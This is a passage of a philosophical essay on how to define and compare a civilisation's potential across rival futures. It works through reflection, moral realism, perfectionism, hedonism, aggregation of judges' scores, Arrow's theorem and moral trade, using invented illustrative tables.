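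People also need to decide how to reflect. Forethought lists some of the choices: how to resolve conflicts among one's own preferences, how much weight to give intuitions relative to a simple theory, which arguments to count as persuasive, and how far to move from one's original views. The order in which people learn things may matter too. Suppose a delegate must experience life in each of the three futures before she votes. If she starts with C and takes on its temperament, she may see no reason to go on to B. If she starts with B, she may refuse to let anybody adjust her temperament, and so never find out what C is like from the inside.

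We could choose the method of reflection by people's present preferences, but A's people might want to deliberate in a forest and C's people in a state of serenity. Even someone who knew which method she wanted could be wrong to want it. Using the method she would choose after reflecting seems better, but we would need a method of reflection to find out which one that was. Yudkowsky illustrates this circularity with the invented word "flongy", which you can't define by asking what definition you would choose if you were flongier. Accepting any method that people approve of after going through it doesn't help either, since C's people approve of the process that made them content.

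Yudkowsky would begin with a reasonable method and let people use it to improve the method. He accepts that different reasonable starting points may lead to different stable results, and this doesn't trouble him as long as we end up somewhere nice to live. That seems the right attitude for someone trying to make an AI safe. But if one starting point leads to B and another to C, both may be nice places to live, and we still don't know which fulfils humanity's potential.

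A more modest reply is that we can accept some vagueness. Reasonable methods of reflection may lead to different conclusions about the galaxy and still nearly all lead to rejecting a future of permanent misery. Where their conclusions agree, it hardly matters that nobody can say which method is right.

We could also treat our idealised selves as advisers whom we are free to overrule. This fits how many people would probably react to them. Forethought gives the example of a man buying a birthday present for his partner who suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, he would no longer see why she should matter more than a stranger. He may well buy the present anyway. Forethought suspects that most people today would find the idea of such reflection senseless, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or regard their idealised selves as unpleasantly alien. These reactions might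 be mistaken. But idealised preferences appealed to us as a standard because they were supposed to be our own, and it is hard to see why a person should be bound by preferences that she disowns when she hears about them. If she can overrule them, we are still judging by people's present preferences, though with better advice.

### Two rows instead of four

Reflection seems more likely to unite some of the groups than all of them. Suppose that A's people, once they learn that the other planets are lifeless, come to share the view of people today and B's people. C's people also reflect and become a little less dismissive of the other futures, but still think that the quality of experience matters most. The table, again with invented numbers, now has two rows. The last two columns use the same chances as before.

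| Judges after reflection | A | B | C | Expected value at the original chances | Expected value under today's best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People today, A's people and B's people | 55 | 70 | 10 | 53.5 | 62.5 |
| C's people | 30 | 40 | 90 | 47 | 44 |

In both rows, the galaxy now ranks above the quiet Earth. Before reflection, A's people and C's people both ranked the quiet Earth higher. An assembly could therefore rule out A as the best future without taking anybody's side.

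The dispute over C remains. C's people now value B four-ninths as much as their own future, but each side would still say that the other's preferred future loses most of the civilisation's potential. They would also still disagree about the policy that people today think best.

Even people who rank the futures in the same order can disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. Suppose two groups both give B a value of 70 and rank A, staying on Earth, second and C last. If one group gives A 65, staying on Earth loses about 7% of the best value. If the other gives A 20, because it thinks value grows almost in proportion to the number of people, staying on Earth loses 71%. For their rows to match completely, the groups would have to settle the kind of question about diminishing returns that Forethought expects to remain open after reflection.

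Partial agreement is more useful for deciding what to do next. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want. In *Viatopia*, Forethought adapts this idea to societies, whose primary goods might include scientific knowledge, material abundance, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid wars. B's supporters and C's supporters could pursue most of these together for a long time. They would disagree sooner about some items. For example, Forethought also wants to encourage people to reflect on their values, and C's founders might expect this to make people discontented.

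## Judging by a good that does not depend on preferences

Even after reflection, C's people think that their own future, the society designed for contentment, is the best of the three, and everybody else prefers the settled galaxy (B). If preferences are all we have to go on, we can't settle the disagreement. But moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks or wants, so one side may be wrong, just as one of two doctors is wrong when they disagree for years about whether a patient has a disease.

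Suppose that one scoring of the three futures is correct. The rows of the score table are then only opinions about it, and the correct scores determine the civilisation's potential. We can therefore define that potential even though preferences differ, but we may never find out what it is.

### Unknown and undefined potential

Suppose correct scores exist but nobody can find out what they are. The assembly choosing between the futures then doesn't know how much potential C would lose, but a member who says "most of it" is either right or wrong, so the potential is defined but unknown. If instead nothing makes any of the four rows in the original table the right one, the potential is undefined until somebody picks a row. The assembly can know every number and still have no answer, because C loses six-sevenths of the potential by one row and nothing by another.

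The two assemblies might hold the same debates, so we can't tell from people's disagreement which situation we are in. But evidence and argument could bring only the first assembly closer to the answer, because there is no answer in the second case.

Realism also allows us to say that the English landowners of 1700 were wrong about slavery, and didn't just have different preferences from ours. C's people could be wrong about C in the same way, however happy they are with it. But we could be wrong about it too, and to fill in any of the numbers in the table we need an account of what makes a future good, which realism alone doesn't provide.

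### What a capacity is for

The oldest account starts from capacities. In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle argues that a capacity exists for the sake of its exercise. Animals have sight in order to see, and builders have their art in order to build. The exercise also comes first in definition, since we can't define the capacity to see without knowing what seeing is. Similarly, a boy is on his way to becoming a man, and we understand his potential by knowing what a man is, regardless of what anyone wants.

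We know what boys grow into because we have seen men. Aristotle says that a potential thing always comes from an actual thing of the same kind, as a man comes from a man. But no mature civilisation came before ours, so we have no example to show us what ours could become.

Having a capacity also doesn't determine which use of it is good. Aristotle points out that whatever can be healthy can also be ill, and that exercising a capacity is better than merely having it when the result is good, but worse when the result is bad. Skills that involve reasoning can produce opposite results, as medicine can produce health or disease, and Aristotle says that "desire or will" must decide between them. A civilisation's science is a capacity of this kind. The scientists' desires settle what they will do with it, but we still need another way to tell which use would fulfil it.

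An Aristotelian can reply that the two results do not have equal standing. For Aristotle, medicine is by nature concerned with health, and with disease only indirectly, as the absence of health. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (2026) takes this further, reading him as holding that the skill itself gives a doctor knowledge of health and, through it, knowledge of disease, so that even a poisoner's expertise is primarily an understanding of health. On this reading, curing or harming a patient requires a desire as well as the skill.

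This reply works well when one outcome is the lack of the other. But neither a quiet Earth (A) nor a settled galaxy is a defective version of the other. B's people will say that C lacks self-government, and C's people will say that B lacks contentment.

### Kant's unfinished building

Kant applied the same idea to humanity as a whole in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784). He holds that all of a creature's natural capacities are destined to develop completely. In humans, the capacities that involve reason can develop completely only in the species, because reason needs trial, practice and teaching, and one life is too short. Each generation passes on what it has learned, and the process may take more generations than anyone can count. Kant finds it strange that earlier generations should labour on a building that only the last will live in, but he sees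 no other way for mortal beings to develop their reason fully.

Kant thinks that individuals and nations pursue their own purposes and unknowingly advance a goal they might care little about if they knew of it. People need company but also want their own way, and this "unsocial sociability" makes them compete. Without vanity, greed and the love of power, he thinks, they would live in harmony, as placid as sheep, but their talents would stay undeveloped and their lives would be worth hardly more than a sheep's.

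That sounds much like C, which Kant would presumably rank last. His essay doesn't settle whether A or B is better. He thinks people can develop their capacities fully only under a just constitution that gives each person the greatest freedom compatible with everyone else's, and with lawful relations between states, but a quiet Earth could meet all of these conditions.

Kant's argument rests on the principle that natural capacities have purposes. Without it, he says, blind chance would replace reason as our guide to nature, and human capacities would be largely in vain. But a reader of Darwin can accept that nature has no aims. Biologists explain a capacity by what it did for the ancestors who had it. That explanation doesn't imply that the capacity must go on developing, or that it would be good if it did. Kant also treats greed and the love of power as means and reason as the end, although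 all three are natural, so he has already decided which parts of human nature deserve fulfilment.

### Choosing the capacities

Modern perfectionists have tried to say how to choose. Perfectionism, in philosophy, is the view that a good human life consists in objective goods, which are good whether or not anybody wants or enjoys them. Typical examples are knowledge, moral virtue, the appreciation of beauty and difficult achievements. Hurka (2021), in *Perfectionism*, distinguishes a broad form, which only lists these goods, from a narrow form, which grounds them in human nature. The theory extends easily to a civilisation, because Hurka's main principle, as Haji (2010) summarises it in *Consequentialist Perfectionism*, is that we should promote the greatest development of the nature of all humans.

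In *Perfection and Success*, von Kriegstein sets out the three parts of the narrow form. The first is the principle that it is good for humans to develop and exercise the capacities central to their nature. The second identifies those capacities, and the third explains what developing and exercising them involves. Hurka's case for knowledge follows this pattern. He argues that humans are essentially capable of theoretical reasoning, and that exercising this capacity to a high degree means holding many justified, true beliefs that are connected in complex ways. Knowledge therefore counts as a good even if nobody wants it.

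The second part is a problem because humans are capable of cruelty as well as mathematics. Counting every capacity would repeat the myth, which Scheffler found in talk about children, that all potential is valuable. Counting only capacities unique to humans is no better. Fletcher points out in *Perfectionist Theories of Well-Being* that there may not be any, in which case humans would have no nature to develop. Hurka counts the capacities that are essential to humans as living things. This seems to exclude cruelty, because a person who is never cruel is still human. But it includes practical reasoning, which a torturer may be very good at.

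Excluding the torturer by counting only capacities whose exercise is good would be circular, because the capacities were supposed to explain what is good. Von Kriegstein describes three replies that perfectionists give when their theory produces the wrong list of goods. Some accept the odd result. Others concede that some goods have nothing to do with human nature, which lets them add goods to the list but not remove cruelty from it. A third group adjusts the account of human nature until the list looks right. Von Kriegstein allows all three replies to anyone with independent grounds for the first principle. But perfectionists who believe the principle because it yields an attractive list can't also adjust the theory to produce that list.

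*Problems for Perfectionism* (2016) rejects the objection about wrong capacities but raises the "deep problem" of explaining why developing the human essence should be valuable at all. It answers that every theory of well-being faces a similar question. That is fair, since a hedonist can't easily say why pleasure matters either. But the answer shows only that perfectionism is no worse off than its rivals, and it gives C's people no particular reason to develop capacities they don't care about.

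Luck raises a further difficulty. Suppose B's founders build excellent starships, and an unforeseeable burst of radiation destroys the whole fleet. The founders have exercised their capacities as well as they would have if the ships had arrived. Von Kriegstein argues that narrow perfectionism therefore can't explain why achievement is better than competent failure. A perfectionist can still count the loss of the lives the settlers' descendants would have led, but apparently not the failure of the voyage itself.

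The philosopher Martha Nussbaum avoids the circle by treating the choice of capacities as an ethical judgement from the start. Her list of ten central capabilities includes bodily health, practical reason, affiliation and play, and she explicitly excludes the capacity for cruelty. She defines a capability as a real opportunity, so someone who fasts by choice still has the capability to be well nourished. C might fail on practical reason if its people can't form their own idea of a good life. But Nussbaum's list is a minimum that a just society owes each citizen. Both A and B could provide everything on it, so it wouldn't rank them.

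Gilabert, in *Perfectionism and Dignity*, also appeals to something other than human nature, namely the capacities on which people's dignity rests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) notes that perfectionists who don't derive goods from human nature have to explain why some things are on their list of goods and others are not.

Good capacities can also conflict in a civilisation, as they can in a child. Kant's emphasis on the species removes only the conflicts that people can settle by specialising in different capacities. Perfectionists must also decide how to add up different people's development. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one version in which a life with twice as much perfection is worth more than twice as much, so a future with a few geniuses might rank above one in which everybody is fairly accomplished.

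### Descendants with a different nature

C's founders have already changed human temperament, and their successors might change much more. *Prudential Perfectionism* considers the principle that "the good for an x is flourishing as an x", which explains why a person's good differs from her cat's. If C's people have a new nature, they presumably flourish by being contented in the way that comes naturally to them, and C gets the highest possible score. The founders could then raise C's score by choosing a nature that is easy to fulfil, much as they could raise it under the inhabitants' standard by choosing wants that are easy to satisfy.

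Alternatively, we could keep judging C's people by the nature their ancestors had. The philosophers Groll and Lott argue that we have a reason not to make a change that would drastically alter some aspect of the human form, though other reasons may outweigh it. Their claim bears on C's founders, who have to decide whether to make the change. It is harder to see why the old nature should remain the standard for C's people once they exist, since the nature of our ape ancestors is not the standard for us.

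Human nature also might not stay fixed while people changed. Ramsey (2023) rejects the idea of a human essence and bases human nature on how traits are distributed over people's actual and possible life histories. On that account, redesigning people thoroughly enough would presumably change human nature.

A better reply is to base the standard on something that isn't limited to humans. Kant's argument depends on humans being rational, and if reason is what matters, it matters in any being that has it, including machines. On this view, C's founders did harm if they made their descendants worse at reasoning, whatever else they changed. But perfectionists who take this line can no longer derive the standard from human nature, and they still have to argue that reason matters more than contentment.

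### How two theories fill in the table

Suppose, despite these problems, that a hedonist and an objective-list theorist each try to write down the correct row. A hedonist thinks that only pleasure is good. Hurka (2019), in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, points out that hedonists differ on whether pleasure's goodness depends on attitudes. It does if pleasures are just the sensations we want for their own sake, but other hedonists hold that pleasure is good whatever anyone's attitude to it. A hedonist of this second kind ignores the 95 that C's people give their own society, because that number measures approval and she judges by how their lives feel.

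An objective-list theorist counts more than pleasure as good. A review of Hurka's *The Best Things in Life* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes one of his arguments for a longer list. He compares a world where everybody is purely selfish with one where people show some benevolence. The selfish world has better weather and less disease, so total pleasure is the same in both. Anyone who still prefers the benevolent world must think that something besides pleasure is good.

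Here are invented marks out of ten for four goods. The hedonist uses only the first line.

| Good | A: quiet Earth | B: settled galaxy | C: society designed for contentment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Knowledge | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Achievement | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Appreciation of beauty | 8 | 2 | 4 |

Adding the marks is the simplest way to use the whole list, and it gives A 24 out of 40, B 26 and C 16. Hurka also describes a "balancing" structure for a single life, in which a good is worth more when the person has little of it compared with the other goods. One way to apply this to a civilisation is to multiply the four marks and take the fourth root. B then falls behind A because its people have little beauty in their lives.

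The hedonist also has to choose between average and total pleasure. Suppose the population is 1 billion in A, 1,000 billion in B and 10 billion in C. Multiplying each population, in billions, by the mark for pleasure gives totals of 6, 5,000 and 90. In the next table, extinction scores 0 on every scale. A score of 100 means B's total in the row for total pleasure, and full marks in the other rows.

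| Theory | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pleasure | 60 | 50 | 90 |
| Total pleasure | 0.12 | 100 | 1.8 |
| Objective list, added | 60 | 65 | 40 |
| Objective list, balanced | 59 | 55 | 29 |

None of these rows uses anyone's preferences, yet each of the three futures comes first in at least one of them. C matches the best future on average pleasure, but falls short of the best by 98% on total pleasure, by 38% when we add up the items on the list, and by just over half when we balance them. At most one of these rows can be correct, and realism doesn't determine which, so the assembly would still have to weigh rival theories.

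C's people might protest that neither theorist cares how much they love their lives. A hybrid theory seems to give that love some weight. Derek Parfit suggested that knowledge, love and the awareness of beauty may have no value without pleasure, and that pleasure in many other things may also have no value. The good, on this view, is to be engaged in these activities and to want strongly to be. Hurka argues that this is less of a compromise than it looks, because the enjoyment has to fit its object, and whether it fits is not up to the person. Someone who reads poetry while enjoying a massage doesn't get the combined good, because she has to enjoy the poetry. Nor does someone who enjoys a trivial activity, such as counting blades of grass. So on Parfit's view, the delight of C's people counts for much only if C contains things worth delighting in.

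### When neither future is better

Even someone who knew the correct theory might be unable to name a single best future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many perfectionists think that some goods are roughly equal or incomparable. If one life has more friendship and another has more understanding, for example, there may be no fact about which life is better. The same could be true of A's forests and B's discoveries.

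If neither A nor B is better, they may be exactly equal or incomparable. We can test this by imagining a small improvement. If they were exactly equal, saving one more species of beetle in A would make A better than B. If that seems absurd, they are probably not equal, and if B scores 70, no single score for A would be right.

Potential is then partly undefined, even if realism is true and we know all the moral facts. But we can still get many of the answers we want. Suppose B scores 70, C scores 10, and any score from 50 to 80 is equally acceptable for A. At the original chances, the expected value lies between 52 and 61. Whichever score we give A, the dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape destroys 99% of that expected value, and C has at most a seventh of the best future's value. We can't say, though, whether staying on Earth would waste any potential.

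Perfectionists can accept this. Several ways of life may be equally worthy, while others have no value even if people fully embrace them. A civilisation could then fulfil its potential by reaching any of the worthy futures. But an assembly that has narrowed the choice to A and B must still pick one, and it might use preferences to decide.

Bykvist describes theories that give preferences a role alongside an objective good. On an endorsement theory, something is good for a person if it is objectively worthwhile and she endorses it, and preferences may break ties between options that are equally worthwhile or incommensurable. But he points out that we then have to decide whose preferences break the tie or, for one person, which of her possible selves' preferences do. A's people would choose A, while B's people and people today would choose B.

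The dispute is now smaller, because C is no longer a candidate if it is less worthwhile than A and B. Bykvist adds a similar condition to his own rule, under which each possible self judges only the life she leads. He says the rule can settle which life is better for a person, at least if the lives are objectively equally desirable. With that condition, the assembly would compare the 60 that A's people give their own future with the 65 that B's people give theirs, and would ignore C's 95. It would still need a reason to think those two numbers are on the same scale.

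## Using several standards at once

Each standard so far rests on a choice that its opponents can reasonably reject. An assembly might therefore try to use all four rows of the score table instead of looking for the one correct row. It could report what each row implies, keep only the rankings that all the rows share, add the rows together, or look for a new future that every judge would accept.

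### Potential relative to a standard

The most modest of these options is to say that C, the society designed for contentment, realises one-seventh of the civilisation's potential by today's preferences and all of it by the preferences of C's people. These statements don't conflict, just as a hill can be north of one village and south of another. Potential is then well defined, as long as we say whose standard we are using.

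Bykvist considers the same approach for a single life. His two principles, one about which lives are good for a person and one about which are better, contradict each other in some cases. The contradiction disappears if we say only what is good or better relative to each of the person's possible selves. But he calls this "a last resort", because we wanted to know which life is better for her, and we can't learn that from a list of what each self prefers.

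An assembly would notice the same gap. Supporters of the settled galaxy (B) and supporters of C can both accept every relativised statement about the score table, which leaves them nothing to argue about, but they will still vote for different futures.

The reply is that there may be no further truth to find. Forethought describes a simple kind of subjectivism, on which one outcome is morally better than another if and only if you prefer it. On that view, the question of which future is better has no answer until someone specifies for whom. A subtler subjectivist could appeal to what people would prefer after reflection, but she would get a single answer only if there were one correct way of reflecting, and someone who doubts that there are objective values has little reason to believe there is. If this is right, the assembly's members disagree because they want different things, not because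 they are missing a fact, and they have to settle the matter by voting, bargaining or fighting.

But relativised potential is less useful in argument. Someone who warns that an event would destroy humanity's potential usually hopes to persuade people who don't share her standard, and "relative to my standard" gives them no reason to listen. Some warnings don't depend on which standard is chosen. The dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape is bad by the standards in all four rows, so nobody has to choose a row before worrying about it.

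### Keeping what the judges agree on

We could therefore call one future better than another only when the judges agree. Sen (1976), in *Real National Income*, ran into the limits of this approach when he compared the living standards of nations whose people want different things. Fleurbaey and Tadenuma explain that his criterion gives no ranking when each population thinks it is better off than the other.

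The criterion therefore can't rank any pair of our self-endorsing futures, and consulting all four groups of judges doesn't help. They split two against two over the quiet Earth (A) and B, and again over B and C. Three groups prefer A to C, but C's people don't. The judges agree only that each of the three futures is better than extinction or the dictatorship. That agreement is enough to justify much work on preventing catastrophes, but the assembly can't use it to choose which of the three futures to aim for.

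The future that both peoples prefer can also be the wrong choice, as Bykvist's inconsistency shows when applied to a civilisation. Suppose two more futures, D and E, have the scores from his example. D's people give D a 0 and E a −2, while E's people give D an 8 and E a 6. By the Dominance principle D is better, since both peoples prefer it. But choosing D would give the assembly a population that sees no point in having survived, while choosing E would give it one that is glad to exist.

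A defender of Dominance might say that E's people would regret not living in D. Bykvist answers with a case that involves no regret. The self in the first life gives both lives −20, and the self in the second gives both 20. Neither self prefers one life to the other, so a rule based only on preferences implies that the lives are equally good, although the person would detest the first and love the second.

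Bykvist's other objection to Dominance is that it can lead in a circle. Here is his example, with three futures in place of three lives:

| Judges | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's people | Z | X | Y |
| Y's people | X | Y | Z |
| Z's people | Y | Z | X |

X's people and Y's people both prefer X to Y. Y's people and Z's people both prefer Y to Z, and Z's people and X's people both prefer Z to X. By Dominance, X is better than Y, Y is better than Z, and Z is better than X. Each group's preferences are consistent, but whichever future the assembly chooses, another is better under that rule.

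None of these futures is self-endorsing, and Dominance never applies between futures that are. But a majority vote among the peoples of self-endorsing futures can still produce a cycle. In the score table, a majority of the three future peoples prefers A to C, C to B and A to B, so A wins. Suppose A's people came to prefer the galaxy (B) to designed contentment (C), and B's people came to prefer contentment to the quiet Earth (A). Majorities would then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) recalls that the early theorists of voting, including Condorcet, hoped to avoid both instability and arbitrariness. A cycle like this one is unstable, and breaking it by picking a starting point would be arbitrary.

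### Letting something else settle the disagreements

People may agree more easily about parts of life than about whole futures. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen judges how well people live by what they can do and be, such as being well nourished or able to appear in public without shame. He imagines a man who is richer and eats more than his neighbour, but is worse nourished because he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Sen doesn't think anybody would say that this man has the higher standard of living. If the people of every future agreed on a list of such things, we could call one future better than another when it did better on every item. When each did better on some items, we could let each society decide by its own values.

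Pattanaik and Xu (2007), in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, find a deep tension between the two halves of this seemingly tolerant and sensible rule. In *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions* (2008), they prove that the same problem affects any procedure that follows agreement where there is some and otherwise brings in a further consideration.

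We can see this with the judges' scores. Suppose there are two judges, and whenever they disagree, a future that people reach freely ranks above one that somebody forces on them.

| Future | First judge | Second judge | How people get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 59 | 39 | freely |
| Q | 40 | 60 | by force |
| R | 39 | 59 | freely |
| S | 60 | 40 | by force |

The judges disagree about P and Q, so P ranks higher because people reach it freely. Both judges score Q above R. They disagree about R and S, so R ranks higher, again because people reach it freely. But both judges score S above P, which makes the ranking circular.

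According to Pattanaik and Xu, this happens even if freedom reverses the ranking of just one pair of scores, provided that a clear preference survives very small changes in the scores. The assembly could drop that condition, but then a difference of a hundredth of a point might decide the future of the galaxy. It could overrule the judges even when they agree, for instance by preferring R to Q because people chose R. Or it could leave the disagreements unsettled, which seems safest for a definition of potential but doesn't help an assembly that has to choose.

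### Adding up the scores

To get a complete ranking, the assembly could average each column of the score table. With equal weights, A gets 42.5, B 41.25 and C 35. The quiet Earth wins even though only A's people like it best, because everyone else ranks it second.

Like the ranking on the diagonal, this result depends on how we scale each row. If we multiply all the scores of C's people by ten, C wins with 248.75, against 87.5 for A and 63.75 for B. If we leave the other rows alone, B wins when the multiplier is below 0.5, A wins between 0.5 and 1.4, and C wins above 1.4.

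Pivato (2011), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, takes a position between strict agreement and full addition. He allows for minds that policy has changed, through schooling, the arts or psychiatric drugs, and he assumes that we can compare gains between different minds only roughly. One version of his approach ranks one option above another when the first has a higher total on every scale that fits the rough comparisons. If we know that the right multiplier for C's people lies between 0.6 and 1.2, A comes first and C last across the whole range. If we know only that it lies between 0.4 and 2, the order of every pair of futures reverses somewhere in the range, so we can't rank any of them. We therefore need fairly good comparisons, though not exact ones, and it is hard to say how we would get them for people whose emotions have been redesigned.

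The assembly could instead divide each judge's scores by that judge's highest score. Multiplying all of a judge's original scores by a positive constant then makes no difference. On average, A leads with 0.635, followed by B with 0.610 and C with 0.430. Economists call this the zero-one rule, since each judge's worst outcome (here extinction) gets 0 and the best gets 1. Sen objected that other rules look just as fair. For example, we could give the worst outcome 0 and make each judge's scores add up to 1. That also puts A first, with 0.363 to B's 0.348.

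### Lessons from moral uncertainty

Philosophers face a very similar problem when they ask what to do if we don't know which moral theory is true. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) brings together much of the work on this question. A common proposal is to score each option by every theory, multiply each score by our confidence in that theory, and add up the results. An assembly unsure whether to trust a hedonist or an objective-list theorist could combine their rows this way, but it would first have to put the rows on a common scale.

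Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, show that the way we put two theories on a common scale can determine which one prevails. Total utilitarians want the highest total wellbeing, while average utilitarians want the highest average. Suppose we match the two theories' scales by assuming they agree about worlds containing one person. In a world of billions, the stakes are then so much larger for the total view that it determines our answer to almost every question about population, even if we think it very unlikely to be true. If we instead match the scales at worlds with 10<sup>100</sup> people, the average view determines almost every answer.

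They propose a principle of equal say, under which theories that we find equally likely should have equal influence on our decisions. They test several ways of making this precise, and tentatively prefer to give every theory's scores the same variance, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. If we give the rows of the score table equal variance, counting extinction as a fourth outcome, A again comes first, B second and C third.

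Equal say may not be what we want, however. If C's people really do care ten times as much as anyone else, a rule that gives every row the same influence doesn't reflect that. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories actually compare. They point out that we can still adopt it for fairness, so that a "utility monster" with enormously strong preferences doesn't decide everything, or because we need some scale and no true one exists. But a definition of potential needs a true comparison, because only that would show that one future contains more of what the civilisation could have been. The other two reasons concern how to make a decision fairly.

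We also have to decide which outcomes to include when we rescale. Suppose A's people hear of an improved quiet Earth with living mammoths. They would give it 120, while everyone else thinks it just as good as A. The mammoth Earth comes first, with 0.635, when we score outcomes as shares of each judge's best. But A's people now give A only half of their best score, so A drops to 0.510, behind B with 0.568. If biologists then find that they can't revive mammoths, A goes back ahead of B, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B at any point.

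Rescaling afresh for each decision can also produce circular rankings. When the assembly compares only two futures, rescaling makes the gap between them the same size for every judge, so the procedure becomes a majority vote, which can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to rescale once, over all the options that a decision-maker might ever face. They admit that this is much harder to use, since we rarely know where an option falls in that range. Gustafsson adds, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, that equalising variances can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory we find at all likely.

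### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the middle of the twentieth century that some of these difficulties are unavoidable. He considered methods that start from each judge's ranking of three or more options, without scores, and produce a single consistent ranking whatever the judges think. He set three conditions:

- If every judge prefers one option to another, so does the final ranking.
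- No judge is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail whatever the others think.
- The final ranking of two options depends only on how the judges rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.

Adler writes in a book review that if people's preferences are diverse enough, no ranking can be non-dictatorial, respect unanimity and also satisfy a strong independence condition.

Today's standard meets the first and third conditions, but it makes people today the dictator. Majority voting meets all three conditions, but it doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. Keeping only agreed rankings often leaves the futures unranked. The theorem doesn't apply to averaging the raw scores, because averaging uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. But those sizes can be compared across rows only if we can compare the judges' feelings. If we can't, and rescale the rows instead,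 we may lose independence, as the mammoth example shows.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post, states that this holds for rescaling in general: no rescaling that respects unanimity and has no dictator is independent of third options or immune to lying. Future people can't lie to the assembly, but somebody has to estimate their scores, and a supporter of B who fills in the row for B's people has an incentive to exaggerate.

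### Who gets a row

The average also depends on which groups we count as judges. If we leave out people today because they won't live in any of these futures, the raw averages are 40 for A, about 32 for B and 43 for C, so C wins. If we keep all four groups but divide B's people into those near the galaxy's centre and those near its edge, without changing their views, B gets two identical rows and wins with 46, against 42 for A and 29 for C.

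Giving each person one vote would prevent this trick. But with the populations we assumed in the last section, future B's trillion people would outvote everyone else by about a hundred to one, so a future could win just by having more people.

Weighting each future people by its probability has a different drawback, which is that the assembly can change whose opinions count by changing its own plans. At the original chances (30% for A, 50% for B and 20% for C), and leaving out people today, A wins narrowly with 42 to B's 40.5. If the assembly starts to prepare for the galaxy and raises B's chance to 80%, with 10% each for A and C, B wins by 55 to 40. A similar problem arose when "today" moved with the judge.

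The philosopher Richard Pettigrew recommends counting several judges even for a single person. In *Choosing for changing selves*, he describes deciding whether to adopt a child, when becoming a parent might change what he values. He argues that he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values rather than one unified person. This is quite attractive for a person, since whichever self comes about will have grown out of the present one and will remember the decision. A civilisation's possible peoples have much weaker ties to each other. At most one of the peoples of A, B and C will ever exist, and it isn't obvious why B's people should have a say about a world in which they are never born.

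### A future that everyone can accept

So far, we have compared ways of ranking much the same list of futures. Now suppose the civilisation could also reach a mixed future, M, in which settlers take lifeless star systems but leave most of the galaxy and nearly all of Earth alone, and adults can choose to join communities like C.

| Judges | Score for M | Share of their best | Expected value at the original chances |
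|---|---|---|---|
| People today | 60 | 86% | 52 |
| A's people | 50 | 83% | 34 |
| B's people | 60 | 92% | 45.5 |
| C's people | 80 | 84% | 30 |

Nobody ranks M first, but every judge gives it at least 83% of their best score. Without M, the assembly's best option by all four standards together would be A, which C's people give only 21% of their best score. By Forethought's definition, M would be a mostly-great future by every standard, though near-best only for B's people. The assembly could therefore say that M would realise most of the civilisation's potential, without deciding whose standard is correct.

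All four groups would also prefer M for certain to the original gamble between A, B and C, which makes M a natural result of bargaining. The mathematician John Nash proposed multiplying together each group's gain over what it could expect without a deal, then choosing the option with the highest product. Multiplying one group's scores by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the choice of scale doesn't affect which option is chosen. If the groups get the original gamble when they fail to agree, M is the only one of the four futures that leaves all of them better off. Compared with the gamble, people today would lose 2 points under A and 42 under C, and A's people would lose 14 under B.

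But the outcome of bargaining depends on what happens if it fails. People today could pursue their own best policy, which has an expected value of 62 for them, so they have no selfish reason to accept M's 60. The other three groups can't offer them anything in exchange, since they don't exist yet. Only people alive at the same time, such as today's supporters of A, B and C, could actually bargain. Choosing M would also lead to a fifth group of people, who would need their own row in the table. They might value the arrangement, or the settlers among them might come to resent that so many stars were left empty.

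### When moral trade works

Forethought argues that groups alive at the same time could gain enormously from moral trade, in which people exchange things to make the world better by their own standards. For example, if Annie cares about recycling and Bob is bothered by litter, Bob might agree to start recycling if Annie stops littering. On a larger scale, most people might want a pleasant, fairly ordinary utopia, while a small minority of total utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible. Each group would get almost everything it wanted if the majority took the Milky Way and left the other reachable galaxies to the minority.

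This works because the groups want different things. One may care about habitable planets and another about beautiful regions of space, or one may want its goods soon while another is happy to wait. Two groups can sometimes use the same resources. For example, hedonists and people who value wisdom could build a society whose members are both blissful and wise. C's supporters might accept a similar society if wisdom didn't spoil the contentment. Forethought expects advanced AI to help by finding such bargains and enforcing contracts between groups that don't trust each other.

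Trade is much harder when two groups want the same resources for different purposes and neither ever has enough. Suppose each group's value grows in direct proportion to the number of stars it controls, and neither values what the other does with its stars. However they divide the stars, their shares of the best possible value add up to 100%, so an equal split gives each of them 50% and they can't both get more. Similar views may be especially hard to reconcile. Two religious groups that value the worship of different gods can gain less from trading with each other than either could from trading with an environmentalist, because nobody can devote the same act of worship to both gods.

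Threats could make bargaining worse than having no contact. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her what she wants. Whatever he does, he will probably think the world worse than it would have been without her. On many moral views, bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, so carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value. Forethought adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. It also doubts that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

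Moral trade also requires each view to have supporters with something to offer. If a handful of people hold all the power, most views will have no supporters who can trade. Majority rule can have a similar effect even when power is widely spread, because a majority may ban something it only mildly dislikes, even if a minority values it above everything else. If most people today find C horrible, they might ban communities like C everywhere, including in star systems that nobody else wants.

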